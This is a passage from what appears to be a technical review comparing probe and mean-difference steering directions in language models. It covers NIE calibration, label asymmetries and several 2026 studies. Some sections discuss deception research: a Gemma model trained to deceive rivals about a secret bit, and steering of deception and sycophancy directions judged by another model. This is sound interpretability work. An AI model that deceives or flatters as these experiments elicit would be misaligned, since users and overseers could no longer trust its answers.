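In the example, cos φ = 30/(√82 × √18), or about 0.78. The push is about (3.29, 0.37). Its length is 78 per cent of the activation gap, but it covers only 61 per cent of the distance along Δμ.

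The effect of this on the answer depends on how the later layers use the two numbers. The table compares the push along the mean difference, which is (3, 3), with the probe's push.

| What the later layers use | Change from the mean-difference push | Change from the probe's push | Probe's push as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first number | 3 | 3.29 | 110% |
| The second number | 3 | 0.37 | 12% |
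| The sum of the two | 6 | 3.66 | 61% |
| The probe's own combination, 9h₁ + h₂ | 30 | 30 | 100% |

The share in the last row is always 100 per cent, because the calibration gives both pushes the same effect on the probe's output. If LLaMA-2-13B combined the numbers in its hidden states as the city probe does, the logistic-regression and mean-difference directions should have had about the same NIE. They scored 0.13 and 0.77, which is evidence that the model uses the information differently from the probe.

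They are weaker evidence that the probe's direction has little influence, because part of its low score may reflect a smaller push. Suppose the model's answers depend only on position along Δμ, and the NIE rises in proportion to the shift in that position. The ratio of 0.13 to 0.77, about 0.17, would then require cos φ to be about 0.41, which makes φ about 66 degrees. At that angle, the probe's push would be less than half as long as the activation gap.

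An experimenter could instead make the two pushes equally long. In the two-number example, this would raise the distance along Δμ from 61 to 78 per cent of the gap. But pushes of equal length can still disturb the model by different amounts, for example if one direction affects many unrelated predictions and the other affects hardly any. Choosing the length that produces the largest effect for each direction has a similar problem, because one direction could have a larger effect just because its push disrupts the model more.

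### Comparing directions at the same side effect

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions at the same side effect, which is the change that steering causes on unrelated text. They studied LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using a layer slightly before the middle of each model.

Instead of comparing only two directions, they calculated a series of directions between the probe and the mean difference:

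w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much the formula adjusts for Σ. A small λ gives a direction close to the probe, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. λ is measured in units of τ, the within-class variance averaged over the numbers in the hidden state. In the two-number example, τ is 5, and the cosine with Δμ rises from 0.78 at λ = 0 to 0.93 at λ = τ. The probe here is computed from a formula rather than trained step by step, so the results may not apply exactly to every trained probe.

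To measure the side effect, Sadeghi and Becker took 200 neutral sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They compared the model's predictions for the next token with and without steering:

K = average of Σₜ P(t) log[P(t)/P*(t)]

Here Σₜ means a sum over all tokens t, P(t) is the token's normal probability and P*(t) is its probability with steering. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if steering changes nothing. The comparison then had three steps:

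1. They steered along the mean difference with a push equal to 10 per cent of the hidden state's length (1 per cent in Gemma), and took the resulting K as the budget.
2. They steered along every other direction at six strengths and recorded both K and the effect on the concept.
3. They interpolated between the strengths to find the effect each direction has when its K equals the budget.

For truthfulness, they used questions from TruthfulQA and measured how much steering increased the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the first 24 words of a restaurant or shop review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and compared eight positive next words, such as "great", with eight negative ones, such as "terrible". These effects are not NIEs, because they are not divided by an output gap.

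The best directions for probing were close to λ = τ for both concepts in all three models. With these directions, a randomly chosen example with the concept scored higher than one without it 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the mean difference. The best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10τ and 316τ.

For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's effect when their side effects were equal. The side-effect budget allowed the probe directions a longer push than the mean difference, so a shorter push can't explain this result. No direction in the series was clearly better than the mean difference for truthfulness. The largest improvement was 9.6 per cent, in Qwen, just below the 10 per cent the researchers had required in advance.

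For sentiment, the best probe steered the model about as well as the mean difference, with 99 to 111 per cent of its effect. Sadeghi and Becker also chose an intermediate direction using one set of reviews, and its effect on a separate set was 27 to 56 per cent larger than that of the mean difference.

Much of this difference between the concepts arose because the steering prompts did not match the texts used to find the directions. The sentiment directions came from the first 120 words of each review, but the steering prompts contained only 24 words and the added phrase. Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the experiment with matching texts, which for truthfulness meant removing an instruction from the steering prompt. The table gives the effect of the direction at λ = τ as a percentage of the mean difference's effect.

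| Concept and model | Original texts | Matching texts |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 100% | 54% |

With matching texts, the advantage of an intermediate direction for sentiment disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank from 56 to 31 per cent in Qwen. The 130 per cent advantage for truthfulness in Gemma arose mainly because the effect of the mean difference fell by about two-thirds without the instruction. Even in that case, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were.

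The angle between each direction and Δμ explains most of the differences in the directions' effects. Sadeghi and Becker predicted each direction's effect by multiplying its cosine with Δμ by how much harder the budget allowed them to push. Across the 14 directions, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was between 0.91 and 1.00 in every model and for both concepts. The predictions were less accurate about the size of the effects. For truthfulness at λ = τ, the predicted effect was 38 per cent for LLaMA and 33 per cent for Gemma, but the measured effects were 21 and 64 per cent.

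Directions at the probe end of the series had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, and the budget allowed pushes 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as for the mean difference. Marks and Tegmark's calibration would have made these probes seem even weaker, because the part of each push along Δμ would have been only 6 to 21 per cent of the gap (the square of the cosine). The cosine of 0.41 that could explain the city scores in LLaMA-2-13B falls within the same range, though that range comes from different models.

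The finding that the best probe is not the best steering direction held up under several other changes. Across ten layers per model, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They also stayed at 3τ or above when the researchers varied the side-effect budget from a quarter to four times its original size.

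The two methods differed less in a test with a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward answering "I don't know" to factual questions. On questions that a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering along the mean difference raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Steering along the probe's direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, and steering along a random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1.

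Directions with equal side effects on Wikipedia sentences may still disrupt the task by different amounts. The experimenters also steered from the last token of the prompt onward, including the answer tokens in the truthfulness test. Steering there is closer to the output than steering at the end of a statement, and may affect the choice of words more directly. For truthfulness, both the directions and the test questions came from TruthfulQA, so this experiment, unlike Marks and Tegmark's, does not show whether the directions work on other topics.

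### Truth directions when the model has more context

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied mean-difference directions for truth in four newer models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and SmolLM families. These directions classified truth reasonably accurately, but less accurately than logistic regression. They also report that steering along these directions reliably flips the models' outputs. This extends the basic steering result to newer models, but it doesn't show whether a trained probe would have steered them better or worse.

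They mainly asked how the truth vector changes when the prompt contains background information, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis. In early layers, the vectors with and without this context were roughly at right angles. The vectors became more similar in the middle layers but were never identical. The context also generally increased the distance between the hidden states for true and false answers.

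Marks and Tegmark computed their directions from single statements but used them in a prompt with two solved examples before the test statement. If such examples have an effect similar to that of the context Adarsh and colleagues studied, a direction from single statements could be slightly wrong, and a push equal to its activation gap could be too short. Both problems could affect any kind of direction, so experimenters should ideally compute directions from text in the same format as the test prompts.

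### Where trained directions do better

Im and Li compared steering vectors on seven behaviours, including refusal and wealth-seeking, in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference was better than the classifier's vector at both encouraging and suppressing all seven. When they encouraged refusal, for example, the average probability of the intended answer was 88 per cent with the mean difference and 79 per cent with the classifier's vector.

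Length could again explain part of this. For corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the two vectors pointed in similar directions, but the classifier's was much shorter. Im and Li chose the best multiplier for each vector, up to a maximum of 3, which may have been too low to make up for the difference in length.

The results were more mixed when the model wrote its own answers. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how well it matched the behaviour, and Im and Li compared the ratings after adding and subtracting each vector. The mean difference had the larger effect for four behaviours and the classifier for three. For corrigibility, the ratings differed by 7.58 points with the classifier and 2.28 with the mean difference.

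The mean difference also did harm on multiple-choice questions where the model already preferred the intended answer. It lowered the probability of that answer by 7 to 53 percentage points, while the classifier's vector raised it slightly for every behaviour. Im and Li point out that the mean difference is the best fixed shift for moving negative examples to positive ones, which does not make it a good shift for examples that are already positive. A full-sized shift may move these well beyond the usual range. Sycophancy is another difficult case for the mean difference, whose score in Bajwa and Poesio's experiments changed sign with the size of the shift.

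*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) has the clearest results in favour of trained directions. They tested nine Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on 29 grammatical tasks. In one task, the model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". For each method, they found a direction from 400 examples and tested it on 100 others.

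To test a direction, they replaced a hidden state's position along it with that of the hidden state from the other sentence in the pair, as in distributed alignment search (DAS). They measured how far this moved the odds from "is" toward "are", using the logarithm of the change in odds. The table gives the average effects for the largest model. The control task replaces the correct next words with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give", and the last column gives each method's effect minus its effect on the control task.

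| Direction | Effect (log odds) | Effect minus control |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Mean difference | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Linear discriminant (Σ⁻¹Δμ) | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had by far the largest effect in every model, as expected, since it searches for directions that change the output. But it could also make the models produce the arbitrary words. Subtracting this effect removed its lead over the linear probe in all models with at least 160 million parameters, and its lead over the mean difference in the three largest. Much of its advantage therefore probably came from the search.

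Linear probes were also better than the mean difference in all nine models, before and after the subtraction. The calibration doesn't explain this. Replacing the position along a direction shifts a hidden state, on average, by the projection of Δμ onto that direction, as in Marks and Tegmark's experiment. The probe's shift was therefore shorter on average, yet it had the larger effect, as in the two-number example when the later layers mostly use the first number.

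The choice of test sentences may matter here. Arora and colleagues found and tested each direction on sentences built from the same templates, so a probe's adjustments for other features should still have been useful in the test. Marks and Tegmark found directions using statements about cities or numbers and tested them on statements about Spanish words, where those adjustments may have been wrong. Arora and colleagues also studied grammatical tasks in Pythia models, while Marks and Tegmark studied truth judgements in LLaMA-2. For most models, Arora and colleagues reported the better of two probes with different training settings.

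The poor result for the linear discriminant shows how much the estimation method matters. In theory, the discriminant's direction is the same as logistic regression's when both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ. But its formula requires an estimate of Σ, and 400 examples are too few to estimate it for hidden states with thousands of dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker had the same shortage of data and used λ to stabilise the estimate. An experimenter who finds that a probe's direction has no effect should therefore try other penalties or values of λ before concluding that the model doesn't use the information.

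## Why steering toward one label works better than toward the other

In LLaMA-2, steering true statements toward FALSE usually worked better than steering false statements toward TRUE. Marks and Tegmark tested ten directions computed from true and false statements in each of the 13B and 70B models. The normalised indirect effect was higher toward FALSE in 19 of the 20 cases. In the 70B model, for example, the logistic-regression direction from city statements scored 0.55 toward TRUE and 0.99 toward FALSE. The one exception, logistic regression on "larger than" comparisons in the 13B model, was almost a tie, with 0.28 toward TRUE and 0.27 toward FALSE. On average, the score toward FALSE was higher by 0.14 in the 13B model and by 0.37 in the 70B model.

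The 20 cases are weaker evidence than 20 independent tests would be, because they all use the same Spanish translation statements and the same two solved examples. Within each model, they also share the same unsteered answers, so one quirk of the prompt could produce most of the pattern. But an explanation should also account for the mean-difference direction from the "likely" dataset of probable and improbable text, which showed the opposite pattern in both models.

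### Steering toward metaphor

Li and colleagues found a similar imbalance between "metaphoric" and "literal". They studied eight instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on three tasks:

- In identification, the model sees four solved examples and then labels a sentence as metaphoric or literal.
- In interpretation, the model judges whether a paraphrase is apt. "The cake is delicious" is an apt paraphrase of "The cake is heaven", and "The cake is not delicious" is an inapt one.
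- In generation, the model explains in its own words what an adjective means in a given sentence.

The adjective sentences came from an existing collection of adjective–noun pairs. ChatGPT produced the noun sentences by shortening human-written metaphors to the form "The book is a puzzle", and the researchers checked the results by hand.

They chose where to steer by patching hidden states between sentences such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry", and found that the same places mattered as for truth. They steered at the full stop, in layer 11 for Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the NIEs of the mean-difference direction in that model.

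| Task | Direction from | Tested on | Toward "literal" or "inapt" | Toward "metaphoric" or "apt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Adjectives | Adjectives | 0.227 | 0.471 |
| Identification | Nouns | Nouns | 0.195 | 0.449 |
| Identification | Adjectives | Nouns | 0.138 | 0.254 |
| Identification | Nouns | Adjectives | 0.230 | 0.666 |
| Interpretation | Nouns | Nouns | 0.355 | 0.564 |

Logistic regression had the same imbalance in all five rows, but its scores were tiny (0.051 at most). Li and colleagues note that the NIEs for metaphor are lower than those for truth, and suggest this is because metaphor is harder to judge. Steering at one layer instead of seven may also have lowered the metaphor NIEs.

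They explain the imbalance by saying that people can more easily read a literal sentence as a metaphor than the reverse. A reader can take "warm coffee" as a metaphor by imagining the coffee as a person, but a "warm welcome" is hard to take literally. This doesn't explain the last row of the table, because the labels there concern the quality of a paraphrase.

The other models are also less consistent than this explanation would suggest. The appendix table that lists their results gives the scores for Llama-3.1-8B under the opposite headings from the main table, with one score as 0.355 instead of 0.449. The appendix headings are probably swapped, because that model's flip rates match the main table: literal sentences flipped more often than metaphoric ones for both adjectives and nouns (75 and 52 per cent for nouns). If so, steering adjective sentences along the adjective direction worked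 better toward "metaphoric" in Gemma-2-27B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen2.5-72B, but worse in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. For nouns, steering worked better toward "literal" in Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-9B and both Qwen models, unlike in Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.467 toward "literal" and 0.081 toward "metaphoric".

Li and colleagues conclude from Llama-3.1-8B that the mean difference steers better than logistic regression, but the same table shows that logistic regression often did better in the Gemma models. In Gemma-2-27B, it scored 0.774 toward "metaphoric" on adjectives, compared with 0.387 for the mean difference.

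The generation results fit the reinterpretation argument better. Li and colleagues steered seven models by five times the mean difference at every token they generated. Qwen2.5-72B then judged whether each explanation had changed from literal to metaphorical or the reverse. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B explained "icy" in "icy pavement" as "extremely cold and slippery"; after steering, it wrote "extremely cold and unfriendly". The flip rate was higher toward metaphorical than toward literal in all seven models, averaging 37 per cent compared with 18 per cent. The difference was largest in Llama-3.1-8B (44 per cent compared with 3 per cent).

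They also steered within a subspace of 16 or 32 dimensions, found with distributed alignment search (DAS). The flip rate was higher toward metaphor than toward the other label in five models, equal for the two labels in Gemma-2-9B, and slightly lower toward metaphor in Qwen2.5-72B (15 per cent against 19 per cent).

With a push of ten times the mean difference, the flip rates in Qwen2.5-7B were 57 per cent toward metaphor and 1 per cent toward literal. But an answer counted as a failure if any word appeared three or more times, so the low rate toward literal may be partly because those pushes made the text repetitive sooner. The judge model is another source of error, since it agreed with a human annotator on 79 of 100 outputs from Gemma-2-9B.

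### What the difference between two NIEs measures

If both experiments use the same statements, subtracting one NIE from the other gives

NIE (true → false) − NIE (false → true) = ((PD+ + PD−) − (PD+* + PD−*)) / (PD+ − PD−)

PD+ + PD− is twice the midpoint of the unsteered averages, and PD+* + PD−* is twice the midpoint of the steered ones. So the two scores are equal exactly when steering doesn't move the midpoint. If the score for steering toward FALSE is higher, the midpoint has moved toward FALSE by half the difference between the scores, in units of the output gap.

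In the invented example, steering moved one average from −0.60 to 0.27 and the other from 0.50 to −0.16. The midpoint rose from −0.05 to 0.055, about 9.5 per cent of the output gap, and the NIEs (0.79 and 0.60) differed by twice that. For the city direction in LLaMA-2-70B, the NIEs were 0.55 and 0.99, so the midpoint moved toward FALSE by 22 per cent of the gap. For the "likely" direction in the same model, it moved toward TRUE by about 20 per cent.

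The sum of the two scores is also informative:

NIE (true → false) + NIE (false → true) = 1 + (PD−* − PD+*) / (PD+ − PD−)

If the sum is above 1, the steered false statements have a higher average than the steered true ones, so steering has reversed their order. For adjectives in Llama-3.1-8B, the sum is 0.227 + 0.471 = 0.698. After each group was steered toward the opposite label, the metaphoric sentences still had a higher average score for "metaphoric" than the literal ones, by about 30 per cent of the original gap.

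These equations are only algebra, but they narrow the question to why adding θ to one class and subtracting it from the other don't have equal and opposite effects on the average answer.

### The probability scale

The imbalance can arise entirely from measuring answers as probabilities. Suppose the logit difference d is −4 for every false statement and +2 for every true one, and no other token has any probability. Adding θ raises d by 3, and subtracting θ lowers it by 3.

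| Steering | d before and after | PD before and after | NIE from logits | NIE from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False → true | −4, −1 | −0.96, −0.46 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| True → false | +2, −1 | 0.76, −0.46 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Both pushes close half the gap in logits, but the push on the true statements has more than twice the effect on probabilities. The model is very confident that the false statements are false, so moving their logit from −4 to −1 mostly reduces excess confidence. It is less confident about the true statements, so a push of the same size moves them across the steep part of the curve, where probabilities change fastest.

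This model leans toward FALSE, because −4 is further from zero than +2. In general, if the two pushes are equal in logits and smaller than the logit gap, steering toward the answer the model already leans to gives the higher NIE. At pushes of ±6, both NIEs are 1. With larger pushes, the imbalance reverses. For example, pushes of ±9 give NIEs of 1.13 toward TRUE and 1.02 toward FALSE.

The scale could therefore explain why steering toward FALSE worked better for most directions in LLaMA-2, if the models leaned toward FALSE on the Spanish statements. But it doesn't easily explain the results for the "likely" direction, which started from the same unsteered answers. In the 13B model, the city direction scored 0.77 toward TRUE and 0.90 toward FALSE, while the "likely" direction scored 0.70 and 0.54. All four scores are below 1, so in this simple account both directions should favour the same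 label. Real statements don't all have the same d, so the argument isn't conclusive, but at least one of the directions probably had unequal effects in logits as well.

### A default toward one answer

A model might favour one answer word for reasons unrelated to the statement. Marks and Tegmark found such a bias when they measured the models' accuracy without steering. Moving the threshold on P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) so that the model labelled half the statements true improved accuracy by a few percentage points.

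The order of the solved examples is one possible cause. In the steering prompt for truth, their labels are FALSE and then TRUE. In both identification prompts for metaphor, they are metaphoric, literal, metaphoric and literal. A model that continued the alternation would next answer FALSE for truth and "metaphoric" for metaphor, and steering toward these labels worked better in LLaMA-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. But steering toward "apt" also worked better with the interpretation prompt, where the labels are apt, inapt, inapt and apt, and no next label is obvious. Alternation is therefore at most part of the explanation. An experimenter could easily test it by reversing the order of the examples.

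A lean that exists before steering affects the NIE mainly through the probability scale, so measuring in logits should remove most of its effect. Steering can also create a lean by disrupting the model. Suppose d is −3 for false statements and +3 for true ones, and θ changes it by 3 in the intended direction. Suppose also that steering in either direction disrupts the model in a way that favours FALSE, lowering d by 1. Both groups then end at −1. The NIE in logits is 2/6 = 0.33 toward TRUE and 4/6 = 0.67 toward FALSE, even though the unsteered answers were balanced.

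The disruption may also depend on whether the vector is added or subtracted. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measured how steering Gemma-2-2B affects its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Some pushes improved accuracy slightly, and equally large pushes in the opposite direction removed the improvement or reduced accuracy.

### Text that still contradicts the label

After steering, later layers can still compare "goat" with "fruta" in a false statement, and "fruit" with "fruta" in a true one. In both cases, the words conflict with the label being steered toward. This conflict produces an imbalance only if evidence against one label counts for more than evidence against the other.

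A single error makes a statement false, so a model might answer TRUE only if both the steered hidden states and a later comparison of the words indicate a true statement. Changing only one of these signals could then turn TRUE into FALSE but not FALSE into TRUE, as in the patching example where the model needed both signals.

The LLaMA-2 results fit this account fairly well. The imbalance was larger in the 70B model, where the truth directions scored 0.54 to 0.81 toward TRUE but 0.89 to 1.03 toward FALSE. In that model, information about the Spanish statements does not collect over the closing punctuation, so some of it may reach the answer by another route. Steering the end of the statement would leave that information intact, which would hinder steering toward TRUE more than toward FALSE if TRUE needs all the evidence to agree.

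Activation patching could test this more directly, by replacing the full hidden states at the steered positions in a false statement with those from its true version. If even this closes only about 60 per cent of the gap, a better direction at the same positions is unlikely to help much. If it closes nearly all of the gap, the model's access to the original words doesn't explain the shortfall.

### A concept that is not one symmetric axis

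Adding and subtracting the same vector treats "true" and "false" as opposite ends of a line, but the model could instead have a signal for errors that is active only for false statements.

Suppose this error signal is 0 in every true statement and 2, 4 or 6 in false ones, with those three values equally common. Negative values have no effect on later layers, and d is 3 minus 1.5 times the signal. Without steering, d averages −3 for false statements and +3 for true ones. The class means of the signal differ by 4, so steering toward TRUE subtracts 4 from the signal and steering toward FALSE adds 4.

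| Statements | Signal before | Signal after | d before | d after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 2 | −2, treated as 0 | 0 | 3 |
| False | 4 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| False | 6 | 2 | −6 | 0 |
| True | 0 | 4 | 3 | −3 |

The steered false statements have an average d of 2, so the NIE in logits is 5/6 = 0.83 toward TRUE, compared with 6/6 = 1 toward FALSE. Steering toward TRUE falls short because the push is too small to cancel the strongest error signals, and the extra push on weaker ones has no effect because the signal can't go below zero. With more variation between statements, the gap between the two NIEs would be larger.

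The imbalance in the "likely" direction could also come from a signal that works only one way. Later layers might treat an easily predicted sentence as probably true without treating a surprising one as false, since many true sentences are surprising. Pushing toward "probable" would then change more answers than pushing toward "improbable". Nobody has tested this explanation, but it has the advantage of allowing different directions in the same model to have opposite imbalances.

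Some evidence suggests that a single line is too simple for metaphor. Li and colleagues found DAS subspaces with 16 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing a sentence's position in these subspaces with the average for the other label still changed only about 79 per cent of answers as intended in Llama and 83 per cent in Qwen. But this doesn't show that the concept is one-sided, because a subspace of many dimensions could contain several symmetric axes.

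### When the effect depends on the original answer

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that the effect of steering depends on which answer the model already gives more probability. They call the set of all continuations that lead to the same answer an "answer basin", and the total probability of those continuations its mass. In their view, directions found by comparing correct and wrong answers mainly reflect this mass, and seem to represent correctness because the model usually gives correct answers more probability.

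Part of the evidence comes from probes trained without any correct answers. Each training pair contained two wrong answers, labelled only by which one the model assigned the higher probability. On new four-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B gave its highest score to the correct answer 78 per cent of the time. Choosing the answer text with the highest average log probability per token was correct 50 per cent of the time.

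The steering test used Gemma-3-4B and questions about social bias and safety. The steering vector was the mean hidden state of correct answers minus that of wrong answers, computed on questions where the model already preferred the correct answer. Small multiples of this vector were added as the model processed each possible answer. Although the vector was always the same, steering gave the larger gain in log probability to whichever answer the model had originally preferred, correct or wrong.

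This can't fully explain the LLaMA-2 results. If adding θ only strengthened the model's existing preference, it would push false statements further toward FALSE, and the NIE would be negative. Yu and colleagues also steered at a different point from Marks and Tegmark, during the answer rather than at the end of the statement before it.

But a push could both shift the answer and change the strength of the existing preference. Suppose again that d is −3 in one case and +3 in another. Adding θ raises d by 3 and strengthens the original preference by a quarter, while subtracting θ lowers d by 3 and weakens the original preference by a quarter.

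false → true: −3 + 3 − 0.75 = −0.75

true → false: 3 − 3 − 0.75 = −0.75

The NIE in logits is 0.375 for steering toward TRUE and 0.625 for steering toward FALSE, so steering toward FALSE works better. This result depends on a negative push weakening the preference, which is uncertain because Yu and colleagues only tested positive ones. The imbalance would reverse if subtracting θ, rather than adding it, strengthened the preference. The hypothesis can therefore fit either pattern until someone measures how each sign affects confident and unconfident answers.

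### When the effect depends on the true class

In some experiments, steering affects only one class, which can look as if the model uses the direction only for that class. Jayabahu (2026) gives an example in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally but flip for a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations can't tell them apart. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing".

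The ambiguity greatly affected the probes. In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with rewards to deceive rivals, a probe fitted only on conversations with allies ranked the conversations with rivals in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order, while a probe fitted on both kinds ranked them perfectly.

Jayabahu then steered a version of Gemma-2-9B that had only received instructions to deceive rivals, using positive and negative pushes of up to 1.37 times the typical length of a hidden state. With the direction from ally conversations, the share of truthful answers to rivals ranged from 16 to 93 per cent when the secret bit was 1. When the bit was 0, the share was zero for every push except the strongest negative one, which produced 57 truthful answers out of 496.

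The model's preferences before steering may explain the difference more simply than a direction that matters only when the bit is 1. Without steering, the model answered 1 in every rival conversation where the bit was 0, and in about 42 per cent of those where it was 1. Positive pushes made 1 more likely, so they could not change the answers where the bit was 0. Negative pushes had to overcome a much stronger preference for 1 in those conversations than in the ones where the bit was 1.

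Another experiment avoided these extremes. Qwen2.5-14B had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, and both groups contained a mixture of truthful and false answers. From the most negative to the most positive push in the range where the effect was orderly, the share of truthful answers rose from 52.6 to 68.9 per cent when the bit was 1, and fell from 18.6 to 11.4 per cent when it was 0. The first change is 16.3 percentage points and the second only 7.2. In log odds, however, they are 0.69 and 0.57:

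ln(0.689/0.311) − ln(0.526/0.474) = 0.69

ln(0.186/0.814) − ln(0.114/0.886) = 0.57

Most of the apparent difference between the classes therefore comes from the scale. The comparison is approximate because the log odds of a share of answers differ from an average logit difference. Both changes also favour the answer 1. As Jayabahu points out, applying the same push in every conversation can't show whether it changes the model's information about the bit or just makes one answer more likely.

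### Telling the explanations apart

The easiest check is to calculate both NIEs from logits, which requires no new runs if the experimenter has saved the logits. If the imbalance disappears, the probability scale probably caused it. The experimenter can also add a constant to every d so that the two unsteered averages are equally far from zero, and then convert the results to probabilities. In the example with −4 and +2, adding 1 gives −3 and +3, and both NIEs become 0.50.

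The standard experiment adds θ only to false statements and subtracts it only from true ones, so it can't show whether the sign of the push or the class of the statement causes the imbalance. Applying both signs to both classes separates the two. Bajwa and Poesio did part of this by also using negative coefficients on transcripts that lacked the behaviour. If −θ has a larger effect in logits than +θ in both classes, the cause is more likely to be the push itself, for example because it makes the model default to FALSE. If the cause is instead an error signal that can't go below zero, adding θ to true statements should do almost nothing, while subtracting it from false ones should make d even lower.

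It is also worth testing both signs because a direction may steer the wrong way. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found 15 combinations of model and concept in which a direction separated the examples well but pushed the output away from the intended concept. Reversing the sign of such directions improved steering by up to 138 per cent.

The experimenter should repeat each test with several sizes of push, because a difference that already appears with small pushes is less likely to come from damage or overshooting. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that several studies have found worse performance at high strengths, and that there are few theories of how the effects change with strength. In Jayabahu's instructed Gemma model, pushing along the direction fitted on both kinds of conversation raised the share of truthful answers when the bit was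 1 from 42 to 52 per cent. Doubling that push raised it only to 43 per cent, so an experiment with only the larger push would have missed nearly all of the effect.

Swapping the answer words can show whether the imbalance comes from a preference for a word or an effect of the class. For example, the instructions could tell the model to answer FALSE for true statements and TRUE for false ones. This test requires that the model can still do the task with the words swapped. The table lists the results expected under each explanation when the original imbalance favours FALSE.

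| Explanation | With logits | With balanced unsteered answers | With the answer words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability scale, with a lean toward the word FALSE | Disappears | Disappears | Still favours the word FALSE |
| Steering makes the model fall back on the word FALSE | Remains | Remains | Still favours the word FALSE |
| The text contradicts TRUE more strongly | Remains | Remains | Favours the new word for false statements |
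| One-sided error signal | Remains | Remains | Favours the new word for false statements |

An explanation based on the model's original preference is harder to place in the table because its predictions depend on what a negative push does. To test it, an experimenter could group statements by the model's unsteered answer as well as by their truth. If false statements that the model already accepts respond to θ like true statements, the original answer matters more than whether the statement is true.

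A model with balanced answers may still be easier to push toward one label than the other, even when the effects are measured in log odds. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models which of two groups of people to save and added matching cues in favour of each group, such as "I personally would prefer to save" one of them. They varied the order of the options and measured the effects in log odds. In 44 per cent of the cases where a model had no detectable preference without a cue, the cues for the two groups had significantly different effects. On questions about social bias, the figure was 39 per cent. The strength of the original preference explained at most 17 per cent of the variation in these imbalances. The cues were text in the prompt, so steering activations may behave differently.

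## Whether a changed verdict means changed behaviour

Researchers calculate the NIE from a model's one-word answer about a text. A high score for deception, for example, means that steering makes the model more likely to answer YES when asked whether the assistant in a dialogue was being deceptive. The score doesn't show that the steered model is more likely to deceive anyone, because a model may use different information to recognise a lie than to tell one.

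Bajwa and Poesio used the same directions to measure how steering affects the model's verdict and its own writing. In some cases, the verdict changed a great deal and the writing hardly at all. In one case, the two changed in opposite ways.

### Verdicts and written replies from one model

The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the training examples for deception, a system prompt tells the assistant to be honest or deceptive, and the assistant then begins to state a fact. The high-stakes examples pair messages about serious situations, such as a dam that might fail, with messages about ordinary ones. In the sycophancy examples, a professor states a false belief, and the assistant either repeats it or gives the correct answer.

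For each behaviour, they steered along the mean-difference direction, a logistic-regression direction and the direction of an attention probe. An attention probe is a logistic regression that also learns how much weight to give each token. They calibrated all three using the activation gap.

Besides calculating the NIE, the researchers tested how steering affects the model's own writing. They removed the assistant's last reply from a transcript and let the model write a new one, steering every token of the prompt and the reply. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from Anthropic, gave each reply two scores from 1 to 10, one for the behaviour and one for coherence. Each average covers 24 replies.

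The table gives results for the mean-difference direction. Its last two columns list the scores at coefficients of 0, 1 and 2, in that order.

| Test texts | NIE at 1 | NIE at 2 | Judged behaviour | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, similar to training | 1.54 | 1.57 | 4.08, 5.88, 7.54 | 4.17, 5.21, 3.42 |
| High stakes, Anthropic-HH | 0.72 | 1.34 | 1.67, 1.92, 2.38 | 6.21, 5.79, 3.92 |
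| Deception, AI Liar | 0.00 | 0.05 | 2.12, 2.00, 2.92 | 5.08, 8.71, 7.04 |
| Deception, Roleplaying | 0.13 | 0.35 | 6.71, 7.12, 6.71 | 6.25, 6.83, 4.12 |
| Sycophancy, similar to training | −0.53 | 0.68 | 1.08, 9.71, 1.00 | 8.58, 2.88, 1.00 |
| Sycophancy, maths | −0.92 | 0.40 | 1.04, 9.42, 1.00 | 8.17, 4.17, 1.00 |

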